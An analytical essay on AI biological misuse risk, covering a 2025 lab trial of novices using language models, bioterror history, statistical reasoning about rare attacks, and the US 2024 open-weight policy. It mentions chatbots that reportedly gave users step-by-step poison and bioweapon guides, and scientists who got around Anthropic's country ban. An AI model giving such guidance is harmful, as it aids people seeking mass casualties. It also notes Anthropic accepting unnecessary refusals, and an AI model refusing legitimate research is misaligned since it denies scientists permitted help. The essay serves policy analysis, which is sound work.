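Models probably did help people grow cells, the task on which the trial came closest to a positive result. The p-value was 0.059, just above the customary 0.05 threshold. However, a two-sided test would have given nearly 0.1, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that each task is a separate skill. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with models succeeded,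 compared with 62.5 percent of those without. That gap is wider than the one among all participants, but leaving out people who quit weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies in that range. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86 percent. The researchers added this post-hoc analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the pre-registered comparison. Its estimate of a modest benefit is still a reasonable best guess.

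People with models also got further before they failed. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent evidence, though, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. A better analysis, which used only the furthest step each person reached, put the probability of a benefit between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

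### What the interval rules out

The main result was a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning that people with models completed the core tasks at 79 percent of the rate of people without them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet-only group's success rate was 6.6 percent, so the interval is consistent with a success rate with models anywhere from below 2 percent to about 17 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fourfold improvement, but it can't exclude a doubling or a halving.

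The result is more informative in absolute terms. The published counts imply that models added at most about 7 percentage points to the success rate. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without models and 27 percent with them. The trial refutes the expected gain of 15 points but not the expected ratio of 2.25, because the trial's interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

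The interval is so wide because success was so rare. Suppose the true rates were 6 percent without models and 12 percent with them. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the two-sided 5 percent level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. The middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between them. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so roughly 355 people per group would be enough, compared with the 77 or so that Active Site had.

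Pilot tests had led the organisers to expect success rates of 18.8 percent and 40.4 percent, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a difference that large. The work turned out to be much harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. A government that restricted models only after a significant result from a trial like this one would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three.

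The result is still evidence against a doubling of the success rate. The observed counts are about two and a half times as likely if models made no difference as if they doubled the rate. Someone who thought a doubling fairly likely beforehand should now think it less likely, but not dismiss it.

### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans write that some readers took the trial as confirmation that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

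The sceptics have good grounds for saying that benchmarks overstate how much models help people. By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices with models had more than tripled their accuracy in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. The laboratory trial found no effect on that scale, so a forecast of laboratory success based directly on those test scores would have been badly wrong.

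Olvera illustrates the sceptics' explanation in *Tacit Knowledge* with the example of a written instruction to "pipette gently". How gently depends on the molecule, the volume and the instrument, and people learn this by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, draws on the history of state weapons programmes. Her main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet factory that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere. Its staff had samples and extensive protocols but couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until the weapon's designers came to work alongside them.

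Neither essay discusses the trial, and its data fit the explanation only partly. About 80 percent of participants eventually passed the liquid-handling task, although so few passed at first that on the second day the organisers relaxed the rule for moving on to later tasks. More than half of the internet-only group grew human cells to the required standard without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it in person, and they say the high success rate challenges that assumption. The result fits better with the view of Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, who estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

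Success on the other two core tasks was far lower, at 12 to 18 percent. On the DNA task, many failures that had looked like clumsy laboratory work came from unworkable plans. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for this task and 12 finished it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right pieces. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later went back to the participants' notebooks, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that many people had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a combination that could not have worked, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded. That is 41 percent, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

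Choosing the pieces involves comparing sequences on a screen, which takes no manual skill, and the models often got it wrong. Participants who had models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The 41 percent figure probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with a good plan, because the people who chose correctly were presumably more capable to begin with. SecureBio also makes a virology benchmark, so it has some stake in whether people trust such tests. Still, of the 48 people who requested materials and never finished, 31 were following a plan that couldn't work and 17 had one that could. Bad advice seems to have been at least as large a barrier on this task as lack of skill.

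The DNA task supports a different part of the sceptical case, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that people without training can't tell whether a model's advice is correct. Better models could weaken this argument more than any other part of the case, because a novice has less need to recognise bad advice if the model rarely gives any.

The trial can't test the broadest sceptical claim, that much tacit knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, and that a weapon needs many further stages after someone has made the agent. Participants worked separately on separate tasks. They never had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do with or without a model. So the trial also didn't measure any help that a model might give with planning or buying supplies.

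### Unpractised users and unfinished work

People who think the trial understates the danger often attribute its result to how participants used the models. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed a struggling cell culture and asked what was wrong with it. In a post published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

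This is plausible, but the trial offers little support for it. People who used models more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and uploading more images made no visible difference. Prior experience with language models didn't significantly change the effect either. These comparisons are weak, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit from heavy use. People who had models thought them less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show physical techniques, such as how to hold a pipette, better than text does.

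The argument from partial progress is stronger. People with models got further in most of the work, and they might have finished more often with more time. The trial stopped participants after eight weeks and forbade them to study at home or ask other people for advice, but an attacker wouldn't face these limits. However, people without models would also gain from extra time, and nobody knows which group would gain more. The model group's lead also shrank or disappeared at the end of the hardest work. On the DNA task, that group was ahead at every step except the last.

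Righetti calls trials perhaps the "first among equals" of the kinds of evidence, but warns against treating this one as a replacement for other safety testing. The trial examined only one route to harm, in which an untrained person attempts laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. People with some training in biology are better able to ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, so a null result among novices is weak evidence about them. Testing them would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

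### How far the result applies to current models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing such trials as future studies. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. These findings are direct evidence that one of the causes of failure has weakened, but they come from testing the models' advice, not from observing novices act on it in a laboratory.

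Other recent tests suggest that models remain unreliable at some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. But these were decisions by professional researchers, and much of what the novices failed at was more basic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test closer to the novices' work, with 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data. OpenAI built it partly because benchmarks that use polished images from scientific papers may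 miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results, a complaint much like the sceptics' own.

The forecasters didn't expect newer models to raise the success rate quickly. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted a median success rate of 7 percent for people with models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. A trial of the same size would be unlikely to distinguish even 11 percent from the internet-only group's 6.6 percent. The forecasters had greatly overestimated how much models would help in 2025, and they may now have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

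The forecasters also changed their views about catastrophe only a little. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with models and 5 percent without, they put the chance at 0.7 percent. Most of their uncertainty was evidently about things that no trial of novices could settle.

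The internet-only results will probably stay useful for longer than the comparison with models. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work without AI, and virologists' median guess was 30 percent. The actual figure of 6.6 percent gives later trials a baseline. The comparison went out of date much faster because four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. They caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

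Righetti would repeat such trials about every six months and use them to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies run on each new model. He considers the 2025 trial's $1.9 million cost affordable and thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to build. He would accept some months of uncertainty between trials if the chance of misuse is low and the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. He says this reasoning doesn't apply to releases that nobody can reverse, so it doesn't cover open-weight models.

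## What the short record of biological attacks can show

Sceptics of AI biological risk also point out that terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, that the best-funded group to try failed, and that no mass attack has followed the arrival of capable chatbots. This history is useful evidence about why attacks fail, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because the record would probably contain no catastrophe even if the risk were several times the acceptable level.

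### Three attacks and many failures

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh at a commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars in a nearby town with *Salmonella* as part of a plan to keep opponents from voting in a county election. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports 751 infections, 45 hospitalisations and no deaths, and notes that the group wanted to incapacitate people briefly, not kill them.

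Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to hasten the apocalypse, had the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group so far discovered, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which used interviews with imprisoned members. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology. In 1990 and 1993 it sprayed parts of Tokyo and other targets with what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax, apparently without harming anyone. It probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and its equipment for growing and spraying them was crude. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. The cult did more harm with sarin, a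 nerve agent, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review of 42 cases of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats, in which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Al-Qaida tried to make anthrax weapons and failed, according to US officials cited in *Anthrax revisited*.

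Rosenau (2001) asked why Aum's "lavishly funded" programme failed, and inferred that a deadly biological attack may be much harder to carry out than often claimed. Aum's leader went further, Bleek reports, and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. For language models, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes an argument similar to Rosenau's, stressing that biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to an attack.

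Bleek finds it reassuring that Aum had so many problems that solving any one of them would not have been enough, but worrying that many of them came from its own bungling, which a more careful group might avoid. A group's funding also seems to be a poor predictor of its success. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, treat the Oregon poisonings as a warning about small, motivated groups with few resources. Those attackers made hundreds of people ill because they attempted something much easier than Aum did.

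### Plots in which AI played a part

By late 2026, investigators had found at least one biological plot in which a suspect consulted a chatbot. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA charges three in ISIS bioterror plot* reports that in November 2025 police arrested a Hyderabad doctor who had allegedly turned his home into a laboratory for making ricin, a poison found in castor beans. Indian authorities charged him and two other men in May 2026 over an alleged plan for mass poisonings linked to Islamic State, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) cites a lead investigator as saying that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, based on public reports, he had asked for information already available online.

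The case is good evidence that a would-be attacker turned to a chatbot, but it offers almost no evidence of uplift. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment that the doctor had not managed to isolate ricin by the time of his arrest. It also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. Another failed ricin plot is therefore unsurprising with or without AI. Ricin also doesn't spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would provide little evidence about the danger of a deliberate epidemic.

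The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that some of these users received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended their accounts. Some people who ask such questions are surely curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards, so the number of requests doesn't measure the number of attackers.

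The most disputed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could be used for either medicine or weapons. In one case, the research was on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The scientists had got around Anthropic's ban on users in their countries. Anthropic closed accounts but did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence that biological threats aided by Claude were imminent.

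Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had reviewed the findings, was less cautious, calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagreed. He told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. Secrecy can be a sign of one, he said, but scientists may also just want the best tools. Koblentz's reading is better supported, because the published facts fit both explanations.

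None of these cases was a mass attack, so the sceptics describe the record correctly. It is harder to judge how reassuring that record should be.

### The rule of three

If attacks of some kind occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−rn). Statisticians commonly exclude a rate if this chance is below 5 percent. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n per year, a result known as the rule of three.

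Capable chatbots have been widely available for roughly three full years, 2024 to 2026. Three years without a mass biological attack give an upper bound of one attack per year, a rate that hardly anyone was predicting. Lowering the bound to 1 percent per year would take about 300 years without an attack. Nobody has carried out a biological attack with mass deaths since 1970, but even counting all of those roughly 56 years, most of them before chatbots, leaves a bound of about 5 percent per year.

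These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true rate could be far below 5 percent. Citing 5 percent as the risk would be just as wrong as citing zero.

### How much three quiet years should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move someone between two competing estimates, such as the two in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which novices with models later did much better than novices without them.

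Take someone who thinks these two annual rates equally likely. The chance of three quiet years is 0.997³, or 99.1 percent, at the lower rate and 0.985³, or 95.6 percent, at the higher one. After three quiet years, that person's belief in the higher rate should be

0.956 ÷ (0.956 + 0.991) ≈ 49 percent.

An epidemic would be much more informative, because it is five times as likely in any year at the higher rate. The table also shows the results for a sceptic who initially gives the higher rate a 10 percent chance.

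| What happens | Chance at 0.3% a year | Chance at 1.5% a year | Belief in the higher rate, starting at 50% | Belief in the higher rate, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quiet years | 99.1% | 95.6% | 49% | 9.7% |
| Fifty quiet years | 86.1% | 47.0% | 35% | 5.7% |
| An epidemic within a single year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 83% | 36% |

The first person's belief in the higher rate would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent only after about 180 years without a disaster. A government that waits for the record to show which rate is correct will therefore learn very little until a disaster happens. Even then, the sceptic in the last column would think the lower rate more likely.

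Quiet years do count heavily against extreme predictions. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were thought equally likely to be 0.3 percent or 50 percent, three years without one would lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to about 11 percent. Sceptics can fairly use the record against anyone who said in 2023 that chatbots would soon bring a wave of mass attacks.

### Changing models, heavy tails and survivorship

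These calculations assume a constant rate, but the technology keeps changing. Most experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Years without an attack while models were weaker are poor evidence about stronger models, and if only one year with the current models is relevant, the upper bound rises to three attacks a year. Attacks also take time to prepare. Aum was still trying three years after its first biological attacks, so a plot that a 2026 model made feasible might not surface until 2028 or later. Defences can also improve, so the risk may not rise with every new model, but the old record becomes less relevant either way.

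The size of attacks matters as much as their frequency. Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Suppose that 99 of every 100 biological attacks kill almost nobody and the other one kills a million people. The average is then about 10,000 deaths per attack, but there is about a 66 percent chance (0.99⁴²) that a record of 42 attacks contains no such disaster. Someone looking at a record with only small attacks might conclude that biological terrorism is a minor problem.

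Biological attacks could have a heavy tail because some pathogens spread from person to person. Anthrax and botulinum toxin don't spread this way, and *Salmonella* seldom spreads far where sanitation is good. The three famous cases therefore provide hardly any evidence about the kind of attack that could kill millions.

Survivorship bias is a more unusual problem. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010, unrelated to the company Anthropic), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom point out that nobody is left to look back on a catastrophe that kills all observers. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among histories that still contain observers, the share that include a catastrophe is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ). If P and Q are both 10 percent, this share is 1.1 percent, so survivors who relied on their own history would estimate the danger at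 about a ninth of its true level.

This argument matters for extinction but hardly matters for most bioterrorism. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99 percent of humanity alive to record it, so Q would be almost 1 and the correction would be negligible. Unrecognised attacks probably leave a larger gap in the record. Japanese police collected samples after neighbours complained about the smell of Aum's anthrax spraying in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. A 1994 count of biological attacks would have missed the most extensive non-state programme so far discovered.

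### What an irreversible release gives up

Waiting for evidence is more dangerous when a decision can't be reversed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of developing a natural area to show that even a decision-maker with no special aversion to risk should count the loss of future choices against irreversible development. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while more information arrives "option value".

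The same reasoning applies to open weights. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for two years. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it will do 150 units of harm in the second year if its weights are public. Testing during the first year would reveal whether it is dangerous. The developer's choices have these expected values:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
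|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) | 5 |
| Never release the model | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then publish if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Offer a closed version for a year, then publish if safe | 10 + (0.9 × 10) | 19 |

Delaying publication for a year is better than either publishing immediately or a permanent ban, and a closed release during that year is better still. Someone who compares only publishing with a permanent ban will miss both options and choose to publish. Brooks would object that a closed model lacks many of the benefits of an open one, but even if it provided only half the benefit in its first year, a closed release followed by publication would still be worth 14.

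The case for delay depends on the size of the possible harm. If the harm were 100 units instead of 150, publishing at once would be worth 10 and a year's delay only 9. The delay also has value only if somebody uses it to learn something. Without testing, the developer would face the same gamble a year later with half the benefit gone, and would do better to publish at once. Option value therefore supports a temporary restriction combined with serious testing, but not a ban that only waits for certainty.

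### Learning from near misses and parts of an attack

A defender of the rule-in standard can reply that rare risks can be estimated before a catastrophe happens. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by measuring how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail and combining the results. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes a related approach to AI, using historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events to turn capability test results into an estimate of how likely a lone attacker is to cause an epidemic.

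Counting near misses also gives more data than counting years, but there are too few to put a useful limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds. Many of the 42 recorded cases of bioterrorism were hoaxes or threats, and Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, by Aum and by the sender of the 2001 letters. Two attempts without mass deaths give an upper bound of 78 percent. If all 42 cases had been attempts at mass murder, the rule of three would give a bound of about 7 percent.

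The details of those failures are more informative than their number because they show which steps attackers failed at. Researchers can test whether models help with those steps, as the 2025 laboratory trial did for one part of the work. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told The New York Times that experienced attackers may have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it, and that chatbots' logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. A laboratory trial of novices would not detect such help.

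Combining estimates for each part into an overall risk is also harder for attacks than for pumps. Because every step has to succeed, a model that doubles the chance of success at each of three steps makes the whole attack eight times as likely to succeed. Unlike a broken valve, an attacker can change the plan after a failure, as Aum did when it turned to sarin. GovAI reports that reviewers' median forecasts were similar to the author's, but that every forecast was highly uncertain.

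This reply refutes the claim that only a catastrophe could teach us about catastrophic risk. It also weakens the demand for demonstrated harm, because it replaces observed disasters with measurements of parts of an attack and judgement about how those parts fit together. Someone still has to decide which near misses would justify a restriction.

### Invented probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to relying on numbers like these. They argue that a probability deserves weight in policy when it comes from a good record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Estimates of human extinction from AI have neither, so they are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. A forecaster's success with ordinary questions doesn't establish skill at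 predicting events that almost never happen. If governments accept such numbers, they can justify almost any restriction by multiplying a tiny invented probability by a big enough disaster.

Biological terrorism is a less extreme case, since researchers can study past attempts and test some of the steps involved, but the objection still has force. Three quiet years fit predictions of 0.3 and 1.5 percent almost equally well, so they are poor evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, just as they are poor evidence against a risk. Forecasters also disagree. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did.

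The 1.5 percent figure is a forecast, not a measured risk. Experts gave it for 2028 on the condition that models passed the virology test by early 2026, which o3 had in effect already done. The panel that Parry and colleagues later surveyed gave a median of only 0.3 percent for 2028, even before it learned the results of the laboratory trial. Perhaps the panels differed, or perhaps forecasters had come to doubt that test scores predict attacks. Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts converged once participants had seen the trial results and each other's answers, but that agreement does not show the forecasts are accurate.

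Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number of this kind should not by itself justify a severe restriction. But a rule-in standard comes close to treating an unknown risk as zero whenever evidence is missing, and their objection doesn't justify that. Permitting a release by default also relies on a judgment about probabilities, even if nobody writes them down.

They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders is a good candidate, because it would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI. In the 2025 survey, the experts' median forecast rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent with mandatory screening and a package of safeguards on models. But that package included keeping the weights of frontier models closed,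 so the 0.4 percent figure doesn't show how much of the reduction would require restricting open models.

### The costs of precaution

Restrictions can also lead to deaths. The sceptics quoted by The New York Times warn that limiting what models can do in biology could hold back new drugs, and Anthropic told the newspaper that it accepts some unnecessary refusals in order to be cautious. When a refusal delays a vaccine, the people harmed can rarely be identified, so this harm is as easy to overlook as a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

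By a rough calculation from the survey figures, moving from 0.3 to 1.5 percent adds 1.2 percentage points of annual risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. If a restriction removed all of this added risk but delayed by one year a drug that saves 5,000 lives annually, preventing 1,200 deaths a year would take more than four years to make up for the delay. If the average epidemic killed a million people, it would take five months. The answer depends mostly on the size of the worst epidemics, which is the hardest thing to estimate from the historical record.

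The objection that restrictions hinder useful research is therefore strong against broad restrictions on biology and much weaker against narrow ones. After studying its five cases, Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably identify a user's intentions in advanced biology, and that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most capable models for such work. With a closed model, a company can help a vaccine laboratory and refuse the same help to an anonymous account. A developer can't control who uses a model once its weights are open, so a restriction on release would also keep the model from legitimate laboratories that need to run it on their own computers.

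## The 2024 US decision not to restrict open-weight models

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and recommend what the government should do about them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, did the work. It opened a consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a request for comment that drew 332 responses. On 30 July NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of current models.

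The full report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), finds too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. That finding alone favours neither side, but it led to a policy of no restriction because NTIA applied a rule-in standard. Under a rule-out standard, the same evidence would have been a reason to keep the weights of the most capable models closed.

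### How NTIA reached its answer

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. It included the last condition because a restriction works best before release. Once an open-weight model has been released, it is too late to restrict it. But researchers mostly study models that are already out, and NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

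NTIA also asserted that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. The January 2024 studies that found no significant effect were too small to establish that.

NTIA argued against restricting model weights partly because a ban would hinder outside research into AI safety, might drive investment abroad, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing weights. A ban would also cut off some of the evidence the government needed. NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, because it would leave officials less able to see a danger developing.

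The executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA admitted that size is a poor guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. People were also using much smaller open models, which the order did not cover, to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. These images were the best-documented harm from open weights.

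### A plan to collect, evaluate and act

NTIA wanted the government to be ready to reconsider the decision. Officials would collect evidence by funding research, standardising audits and, where appropriate, making audits compulsory. They would choose indicators for each risk and set thresholds for them. If an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, officials would consider restricting models or taking other measures, such as limiting access to dangerous materials.

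Many of the indicators would come from closed models. Open models tend to match closed ones within months or years, so a dangerous ability in a closed model gives advance warning that open models may soon have it. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". It addresses the timing problem well, because officials can study a model that its developer can still withdraw. But the research has to be finished before open models catch up. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, and its results came out six months later.

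NTIA illustrated the plan with a grid for the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. The columns show how much training that person would still need, and the cells show what officials might restrict. These are three of its four rows.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
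| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |

"Fine-tuning" here means controls on the data that customers use to retrain closed models. In these rows, restricting models becomes an option once somebody without a doctorate could make the weapon with a model's help, even if nobody has attempted an attack. Evaluators would begin with red-teaming, and experts would judge how much the model helped. The plan therefore called for evidence of what a model can do, which is much easier to obtain in time than evidence of misuse.

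The grid doesn't specify how reliably the person must succeed. In the 2025 trial, about one in twenty novices with a model completed the core laboratory tasks, and the share was slightly higher among those without one. An official could take that result as proof either that ordinary adults can do the work or that they can't. NTIA stressed that the grid was only an illustration and conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

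The plan never got much further. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no law obliged agencies to follow NTIA's advice. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for encouraging open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. Some of the evidence-gathering continued at the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which kept testing models after it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the government does not appear to have published the indicators and thresholds that were meant to show when the advice not to restrict open-weight models no longer held.

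### What evidence reaches regulators

Without such a programme, regulators depend more on what others choose to send them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments of at least two pages on 40 federal consultations related to AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About 42 percent of all research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review.

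Tran and colleagues argue that companies' sparse citations conflict with their own calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Their data only partly support this. They counted citations without examining what each one was for, so a comment with twenty links could contain less evidence than one that describes a company's own tests. They also couldn't measure whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind. They don't name the 40 consultations, so their figures describe comments on AI policy in general, not the 332 that NTIA received.

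The study also suggests that industry was not the only interested party. Of the organisations measured for self-citation, 38 (5 percent) produced 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Of these 38, thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses and nine were universities.

Counting citations can't show what evidence commenters left out. AI companies hold the usage logs and many of the uplift results that would be most useful, and a consultation lets them choose what to share. Compulsory audits, which NTIA had considered, would have given them less choice.

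### Six steps for judging marginal risk

The day after NTIA opened its consultation, 25 researchers published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which set out a method for deciding whether open models add risk. Most worked at universities, but some came from Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host such models. They adapted the method from computer security, where analysts list who might attack a system and how. They tried it on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

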